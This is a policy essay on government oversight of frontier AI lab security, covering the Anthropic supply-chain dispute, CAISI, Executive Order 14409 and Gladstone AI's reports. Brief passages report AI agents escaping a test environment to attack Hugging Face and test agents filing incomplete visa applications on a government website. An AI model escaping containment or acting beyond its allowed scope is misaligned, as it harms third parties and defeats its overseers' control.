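Jinghan Zeng used securitization theory to argue in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's leaders present AI as a security matter partly to mobilize local governments, companies and researchers, and that doing so may hinder their own plans for the technology. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if no race is under way, because it makes rivals fearful and discourages careful thought about safety.

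Hendrycks and colleagues defend the security lens by arguing that states are already competing for military advantage from AI and won't stop just because others use gentler language. They may be right about that, but a government can take a threat seriously and still act through ordinary law. A security standard that Congress debates and courts can review is normal politics, even if its supporters always bring up China. The objection to the security lens has more force against secrecy by executive order or a takeover under emergency powers, where officials ask the public to trust a judgement it can't examine.

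### The Department of War and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic tested the fear that officials could use a security label to get their way on something else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

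In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile labeling the company too dangerous to use with forcing it to supply Claude because the department needs it.

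Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that military decisions belong to the department but that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept its terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

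The department's written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. Michael later explained that the complaint about approving operations referred to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call the company during a battle.

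The sabotage claim failed in court. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, two days after the date of his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract language and told him they were "very close".

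Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law behind the designation. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system.

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. The act covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if the company's motives are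 good.

The majority also thought the department had a real concern about reliability, because Claude had already refused some tasks for government users and a defence system that depended on it might fail at a critical moment. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the two judges concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She said that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

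The fear of political leverage looks well founded, though some of what the department did was ordinary purchasing. An army may refuse to buy software that won't do what it wants, and Lin agreed that the department could choose its supplier. But the government threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of the department's business. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while its agreement with the department was worth $200 million at most.

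The dispute had almost nothing to do with lab security. The department based its memo on Anthropic's terms, its attitude and what it might do to its own model, not on any sign that a spy could steal Claude's weights. The department had cleared the company for Top Secret work while the two restrictions were in force. An official with power over a lab's security could punish it for disobedience in the same way, and if the evidence were classified, the public would find it hard to tell punishment from a real security concern.

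Careful drafting would reduce that danger. The contract provision in the defence act ties its requirements to the risk of someone stealing a system or tampering with it, which leaves less room for a dispute over terms of use. A wider law could also give a company notice of a fault and time to fix it before any penalty, and have someone other than the customer judge whether the fault exists.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the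 court reverses this ruling too, the Secretary can treat a limit that a developer has trained into its model as a supply chain risk.

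## Assessment by government agencies

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War was judging a company whose products it bought. An agency that buys nothing from developers would have less to gain from a harsh assessment. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is such an agency, but it tests how dangerous models are, and no federal agency is publicly known to regularly inspect how well developers secure them.

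### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under the May agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers may hand over a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need such a version because a released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, so these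 tests also better indicate what the thief would gain.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, as Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the centre doesn't have the technical staff or computing power of the big technology companies. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The security team that Tarnwick, the invented developer with 1,000 employees, would need to meet RAND's SL3 would cost $15 million.

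Staff shortages probably limit government agencies' testing more than computing power does. When AISI tested two Claude Opus models on a simulated network, each long attempt cost about $85 at list price, so even CAISI could afford thousands of them. But people have to design the tests and work out what the model did. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In his example of an agent that books a flight, a tester who checks only whether the booking went through could miss a serious mistake along the way, so someone has to examine every step.

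In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then. By October the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

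Outsiders now learn very little from CAISI's work. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that, according to June news coverage, the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August, and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

CAISI is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

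Critics fear that officials will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think a centre closer to the president could get more attention and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders could not tell while CAISI publishes nothing.

#### A proposal to tie contracts to the tests

A developer can refuse to let CAISI test a model or can ignore its findings. CNA reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a remedy in a letter to officials on 11 May 2026. Under the proposal, the government would screen new frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and companies that failed would be ineligible for federal contracts. CAISI would lead the work on mandatory requirements, and Congress would set up a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

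The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A large developer that wanted government business would have a good reason to cooperate.

It is hard to decide what should count as failure. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws is dangerous, but it is also the kind the NSA would most like to have, so a test of ability alone would exclude the products the government most wanted to buy. It would make more sense to fail a developer whose security was too weak for its model's abilities, but reviewers would then have to inspect the developer as well as the model. The proposal would also give officials more leverage over companies, which developers have reason to fear after the Anthropic dispute.

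### How Executive Order 14409 works

Three weeks after that letter, President Trump chose a voluntary scheme with no penalty for staying out. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set the scheme up. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but CAISI's department is not in charge. The scheme has four steps:

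1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
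4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Suppose Tarnwick wants to give its next model to a group of hospitals and banks on 1 June. It could ask for a ruling in April, give officials access from 2 May and use the rest of the month to agree on the list of partners. It could also skip all of these steps, because the order expressly creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Even if the NSA found that the model could break into most corporate networks, Tarnwick could release it on schedule without violating the order.

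The government can still put pressure on developers in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer might therefore volunteer for testing because it fears harsher action if it refuses. The same fear might also lead it to avoid testing, since the results could give officials the evidence they need to act.

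The order set a 1 August deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The White House finalized the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in early August. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what a developer agrees to when it joins, or what officials expect it to do if they find something alarming.

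### Whether the order covers a developer's own defences

The opening section of the published text makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section requires an agency to check whether AI companies are doing so. The section on defence covers government systems and critical infrastructure, and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and repair software flaws. The section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

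The order comes closest to setting a security standard where it requires that government access to a covered model come with appropriate protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. An auditor of a developer would look at the same topics, but these protections apply to the model while officials are using it. Even if every agency complied with the order, a spy could still steal a model from its developer after the NSA designated it as covered.

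The scheme may itself increase the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target the model details and threat data that accumulate in federal systems. The added risk depends on the kind of access officials have, which the order doesn't specify. They need a copy of the weights to run a model on a classified network, but not to use it through the developer's servers.

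Under the order, a dangerous capability triggers early access for the government rather than the stronger protection it triggers in most developers' policies. The agencies could have used the same threshold for security too, by auditing the defences of any developer with a covered model. The unpublished framework might include such audits, but the order doesn't call for them.

NSPM-11, a separate presidential memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June, comes closer. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on security. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. They would share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, improve the security of data centres and join the companies in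 practice attacks.

However, the memorandum offers companies help and does not set up an audit. The agencies do not have to grade a developer against a standard or tell Congress which companies declined the help.

### Criticisms of the order

#### Secrecy

Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out whether officials apply the secret threshold consistently. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where courts and independent experts can eventually review at least some of the records.

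She accepts that there is a case for a classified benchmark. If adversaries could read it, they might work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to stay below the threshold.

The risk of cheating is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker reason to hide everything else. Officials could publish how many models they had tested and how many were covered without helping anyone cheat. They could also show the full results to members of Congress with clearances. AISI publishes named models' scores on its simulated networks, and the public can learn a good deal from them.

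#### Favouritism

With a month's early access to a model that finds software flaws, a bank can repair its systems while its competitors' systems remain exposed. Officials help choose who gets early access, and the order has no criteria for trusted partners beyond the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

Hickok argues that the administration can use these powers to make winners and losers. The White House had already said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Without published criteria, a bank that officials left off the list would find it hard to test that claim, because it couldn't show that it qualified.

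In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on the function a partner performs. A rejected company could then at least point to the criterion it thought it had met. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

#### One agency in two roles

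Liu also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research and development centres carry out independent assessments. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a government sponsor. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

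These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies involved. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu admits that another layer of assessment would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint them, and several depend on it for much of their work. The NSA, which is part of that department, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos when Trump issued NSPM-11, according to Breaking Defense. A research centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a model the sponsor relied on was dangerous, or that a developer the sponsor disliked had done well. A second group of experts could still usefully check the NSA's work. The centres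 would also be suited to auditing developers' defences, because they have secure buildings and cleared staff, though Liu proposes them only for assessing models.

#### Models outside the scheme

According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies could fail to identify a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part in the review, if they define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem.

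Experts at IAPS welcome the order but raise similar concerns in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. Theo Bearman wants the agencies to consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. He also notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. He would let qualified third parties share the testing, because government staff may not keep up with the number of new models.

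Joe O'Brien's concern applies most directly to theft. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. The government's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release date, which a model kept inside the company doesn't have. Yet a thief would gain the longest lead from an unreleased model, especially one that could speed up AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to include such models whatever the developer plans to do with them.

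### The Super Intelligence Force

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, which a review timed to a model's release wouldn't have examined. After that attack and other incidents that summer, the administration turned its attention to what developers should report when something goes wrong.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October 2026, has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from that date. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) counts from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February. The vice chairs under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

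Michael will also build the system through which labs report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A developer that has just fought him in court might well hesitate to report its failures to him early and candidly. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes the question of whether such reports should be legally required, but The Next Web notes that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

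The task force's first case involved Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said in an interview that officials told the company to help those affected fix their systems and to prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". A police officer on the beat also checks for problems without being called, but so far the task force has mostly planned for companies to contact it.

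Requiring companies to report intrusions would help. In 2023 such a duty might have obliged OpenAI's executives to tell officials about the hacker who got into the staff forum. But a company can report only what it notices. Suppose intruders get into one company ten times in a year and it detects two of the intrusions, while a second company suffers five and detects them all. The first would file two reports and the second five, so an official who counted reports would wrongly conclude that the first was more secure. To correct for this, someone would have to test how well each company detects intruders.

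The force has also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The theft of weights could come under cybersecurity and the containment of agents under model control, but neither has its own heading. But Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities", according to Asianet Newsable.

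Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes it easier to warn developers about foreign spies, but it may also make it harder for the public to learn what the government finds. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Among Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan says the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubts that it will produce concrete protections.

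Clayton thinks the government already has many of the powers it needs. Before his appointment, he argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws work best when a victim can sue or complain. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken into its systems, but if a spy copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the people harmed might never learn of the theft.

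Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire outside evaluators by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what government testing is for if companies also hire these evaluators. The government knows about secret attacks, so it has a stronger reason to test a lab's defences than to repeat capability tests that others can do.

### Britain, New York and the European Union

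According to the Associated Press, the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which would be roughly $80 million a year. It also continues to publish its results, so outsiders can question its methods.

However, the British institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and it too mainly examines models. Its staff try to get round the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. A model can withstand these attempts and still be stored on a badly guarded server. Britain's main experts on defending networks work instead at the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

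In November 2026 New York became the first American state to start its own programme for testing AI models. A centre at Binghamton University will run it, and more than 80 scientists will contribute. They can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so they won't see unreleased models, records of access or the inside of a data centre. The RAISE Act, a state law, will add some information from January 2027 by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

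The European Commission has the strongest legal basis for examining lab security itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to fix problems. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

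In August 2026 the Commission requested information on security practices, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. The Act doesn't define adequate protection, but companies that sign a code of practice written for it are asked to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An official can compare a company's list of attackers with its answers to the Commission and ask for evidence where they don't match.

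Companies can be fined under the Act for misleading the Commission, which makes their written answers more trustworthy. But an honest answer will still omit any weakness the company doesn't know about. In the summer of 2023, Google could have truthfully described its defences to a regulator without mentioning Linwei Ding's uploads, which it had logged but not noticed.

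## Gladstone AI and contracted advice to government

Some of the most alarming public claims about lab security come from two reports by Gladstone AI. The firm published the first under a State Department contract and the second after visiting a data centre with former special forces operators. It spoke to developers' staff, including some whose employers didn't want them talking to the government. Staff can reveal problems that managers don't know about or wouldn't disclose if a regulator sent them questions.

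### The firm and its first contract

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Jeremie Harris trained as a physicist and had earlier started SharpestMinds, an AI mentoring marketplace, according to Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*. He told GZERO Media that the brothers already knew many of the people they later interviewed. None of this is experience in counterintelligence or network defense, so the firm has relied on others for that.

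The firm earns its money by training and briefing government staff, and says it takes no money from investors. Having no investors frees it from their pressure but makes it more dependent on its government customers.

TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes how Gladstone came to work for the State Department. The brothers began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said another office was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which also deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. After briefings by Jeremie Harris and Beall, then the firm's chief executive, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.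 Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

Gladstone had therefore helped convince its customer that there was a problem before the customer paid it to study the problem. Consultants often find work this way, and TIME reports nothing improper about the bidding. But a firm that had spent a year warning officials about AI was unlikely to tell them there was little to worry about.

The sum was also too small to pay for an audit of the leading AI developers. Three authors worked on the report for 13 months, so the contract paid about $6,400 per author per month before expenses. If a security specialist costs $300,000 a year, as at the invented developer Tarnwick, the whole contract would have paid for one specialist for ten months.

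### What the action plan proposed

Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people for the action plan, which they delivered in February 2024. Some worked for the American, British and Canadian governments, and others for cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the labs. Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* adds that the interviewees included top executives of leading AI companies and experts on weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues describe their contacts at the labs as "formal and informal", so some people presumably spoke for their employers and others without permission.

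The plan has five parts:

- In the first one to three years, the government would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules and control exports of the chips and other supplies that AI needs.
- Agencies would train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and prepare for it.
- The government would pay for safety research and develop safety and security standards.
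- Congress would create a regulator with the power to license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law.
- The United States would seek an international agency to check that countries follow the same rules.

The most drastic proposal was for Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator might set this limit just above the amount used for GPT-4. Developers would need permission to train models above a lower threshold. Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty.

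Harris and colleagues propose setting the limits with a measure they call the AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current best. Their example is a rule that keeps this time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. Suppose a licensed company can train such a model in 90 days on 10,000 chips. An unlicensed group would take 18 months with about 1,700 of the same chips, so the regulator would have to stop it from getting more. If better methods then halved the computing needed, the group could finish in nine months, and the regulator would have to halve the chip limit.

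According to TIME, the plan acknowledges that controlling chips may eventually become impractical if training methods keep improving. It suggests that the regulator could explore blocking research that makes training more efficient, but concedes that this might be unworkable and might harm American companies.

Theft of the weights would defeat the measure, because the thief wouldn't need to train anything. The plan's 18 months therefore depend on good security, which the authors thought the labs lacked.

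Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training without some outside shock. He sympathized with the concern about published weights but asked whether a ban would send open-source developers to Europe. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats.

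Harris and colleagues warn that some of their recommendations may be flawed and say experts should vet them. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that government specialists in weapons of mass destruction had challenged the firm's analysis at workshops it held, but he didn't say what they had objected to.

### What insiders alleged

Harris and Harris recall in their 2025 report that, in the firm's interviews for the State Department, lab employees alleged that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models and that executives at some top labs had shut down calls for better protection. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

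The joke shows what some staff believed. The claim about stolen weights is much more serious, but the authors don't say which models' weights were stolen, when, or how the employees knew. A reader therefore can't tell whether an employee had seen an internal report of a theft or was repeating office gossip.

The brothers gave more examples to The Washington Times (2024), where Jeremie Harris said that lab staff worked on their laptops at Starbucks. How serious this is depends on what the laptops could access. A laptop with a copy of the weights on it would fail even RAND's SL2, but one that could only send questions to a well-guarded server would be much less useful to a thief.

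Edouard Harris told the newspaper about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. That reasoning is poor, since a thief has good reason to hide what he took. But the official was speaking to an AI worker, and an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone before Harris told the newspaper, so someone could have left out a joke or a qualification.

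Gladstone wouldn't say which lab was responsible for which failing, because that might expose its sources. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. The State Department called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" it might use.

### A visit to a data centre

For their second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including data-centre builders and former government hackers. They also talked to dozens of congressional offices about what politicians might accept. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with former members of elite special forces units and intelligence professionals, and assessed its security. They refer once to visiting "data centers", but describe only this visit.

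The visitors looked at the building as saboteurs would. They asked who had made the fire alarms and which company had built the site. One special forces operator estimated that an attacker with the right parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. When the authors asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. The published version of the report leaves out the component and the method.

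The repair time estimate is better supported than the estimate of the attack's cost, because it came from the person responsible for the site, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The cost estimate is one operator's judgement. He had carried out similar operations, but nobody tried this one on the site, and he assumed that the attacker already had everything needed. His estimate also excludes what a state would spend on training such a person.

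Harris and Harris say that simple additions costing a few hundred thousand dollars would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If the site has a useful life of five years, six idle months would waste about $200 million of its purchase price. A $300,000 fix would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by even one in 670.

It is therefore odd that the owner hadn't already paid for the fix. Perhaps nobody there had thought of the attack, as the authors believe, or perhaps its engineers doubted it would work. Testing a spare component in front of both sides could settle whether the attack works without making the method public.

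The visit drew attention to sabotage, which RAND's scale for weights leaves out. Harris and Harris also argue that sabotage can lead to theft. If an attacker disables a company's best-protected site during a race, the company must either stop work or move its model to a less secure site, where the model is easier to steal. Harris and Harris credit Dan Hendrycks with an important exception. A country that only wants to stop its rivals, and is in no hurry, can keep the weights in a safe place and wait for repairs.

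In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reports two more incidents that officials or data-centre operators described to Gladstone AI. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, a failed attack on a single component could have closed a site for months if it had succeeded. The companies and dates are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether either incident is already in the public record.

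### Observation, testimony and inference

Harris and Harris present what they saw, what they heard and what they concluded together, sometimes in the same paragraph. Their main claims about security look less uniform when the reader separates the three.

| What they saw or heard | Source | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A small model's architecture can be worked out from its hardware's power use | A live demonstration that the authors watched | Some states may be able to steal weights through similar leaks |
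| A cheap attack could destroy a key data-centre component | One special forces operator | $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site |
| Two flaws made it possible to reach and copy OpenAI's weights | One former OpenAI researcher | China probably knew about the flaws too |
| China has almost certainly penetrated all the labs | One former defence official | The claim is true, and China should be assumed to have every algorithmic secret |
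| SL4 security would take 18 months to two years to install | One AI security expert who works with labs | New data centres need the security agencies' help from the design stage |

The first conclusion goes far beyond the demonstration. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, far more data than a description of its architecture. If a machine leaked 1,000 bits a second through its power use, an eavesdropper would need about 250 years to collect a one-terabyte model, or three months at a million bits a second. But even at the slower speed, the eavesdropper could collect a 256-bit decryption key in about a quarter of a second and use it to unlock a copy of the weights obtained some other way. Harris and Harris say the technology may be far more advanced than most people realize, but they redacted the evidence.

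The report's opening summary states outright that China has penetrated every lab. Much later, the report presents almost the same words as the assessment of one former defence official. It also cites public cases, including Linwei Ding's thefts from Google and a Chinese group's fake emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that people have stolen secrets from one company and tried to get into another, which isn't enough to support a claim about every lab.

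The meaning of "penetrated" is also unclear. Suppose that each of five labs has 1,000 employees and that each employee independently has a 0.2 percent chance of working for Chinese intelligence. The chance that a given lab has at least one such employee is $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or about 86 percent, and the chance that all five do is about 48 percent. At 0.5 percent per employee, the chance for all five is about 97 percent. The claim could therefore be true in the weak sense that every lab employs an informant, even if no informant can access the weights and China doesn't have every lab's methods.

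The former OpenAI researcher was more specific. He described one flaw that could give someone access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another, found by the company's own testers, that would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said staff had reported the problems to managers and security teams, who left them unfixed for months. He didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. OpenAI told Perrigo that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated, which doesn't rule out that the flaws existed.

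### What the firm advised

Harris and Harris want the government to send the labs regular warnings about foreign spies, and to find a faster way to declassify information that would help the labs protect themselves. This part of their advice would take the least to carry out, and the government could follow it without accepting their claim about Chinese penetration, because a warning can be useful even to a lab that has no spies.

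They also want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab and carry out thorough penetration tests with private teams. They recommend testing new data centres from the design stage, using people who have sabotaged such facilities for governments. This would fill the gap they found on their visit. Harris and Harris don't explain what would happen if a lab refused to be tested.

Harris and Harris propose much more intrusive vetting for a possible national project to build superintelligence, but not for every AI company. Investigators would ask staff about their relatives and travel, monitor their communications and sometimes inspect their personal phones. Harris and Harris admit that these measures would invade privacy and slow research. They would also expand a programme that lets US national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access to secrets, because many of the best researchers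 come from abroad.

The authors think private background-check companies could do this work faster and better than the government's clearance system. They suggest an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the checks without being sued for wrongful dismissal. This would protect the labs, but an innocent researcher who failed a check would have little chance to contest it.

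Some of the evidence for vetting is weak. A former official told the authors that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory had panicked during a power cut because they couldn't make a scheduled check-in and feared for their families. The dormitory's resident assistant had reported this to a counterintelligence office. If accurate, the story is evidence that China pressures students abroad, but it doesn't involve an AI lab.

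### Who paid for the second report

The State Department paid for the 2024 plan. Harris and Harris don't name a client or funder for the 2025 report. The report also lacks the 2024 plan's disclaimer that the views expressed are not the government's. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'* calls the report "government-sponsored", but its source was Perrigo's article, which says only that Gladstone consults for the government. Gladstone may have paid for the work itself or had an unnamed client.

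If a government office commissioned the report, officials had some chance to question the evidence before publication. If Gladstone paid for it, the firm had more freedom to choose its conclusions, but the report was also an advertisement for the firm. A sentence disclosing who paid would settle the matter.

### The case against the evidence, and the replies

The simplest objection to both reports is that readers can't check most of what matters. The sources are anonymous, the labs are usually unnamed, and even some of the recommendations in the 2025 report are blacked out.

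Gladstone's defence of anonymity is reasonable. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI after criticizing its security, though the company denied this was the reason. People in that position won't sign a statement. A full description of the attack on the data centre would also help anyone who wanted to carry it out.

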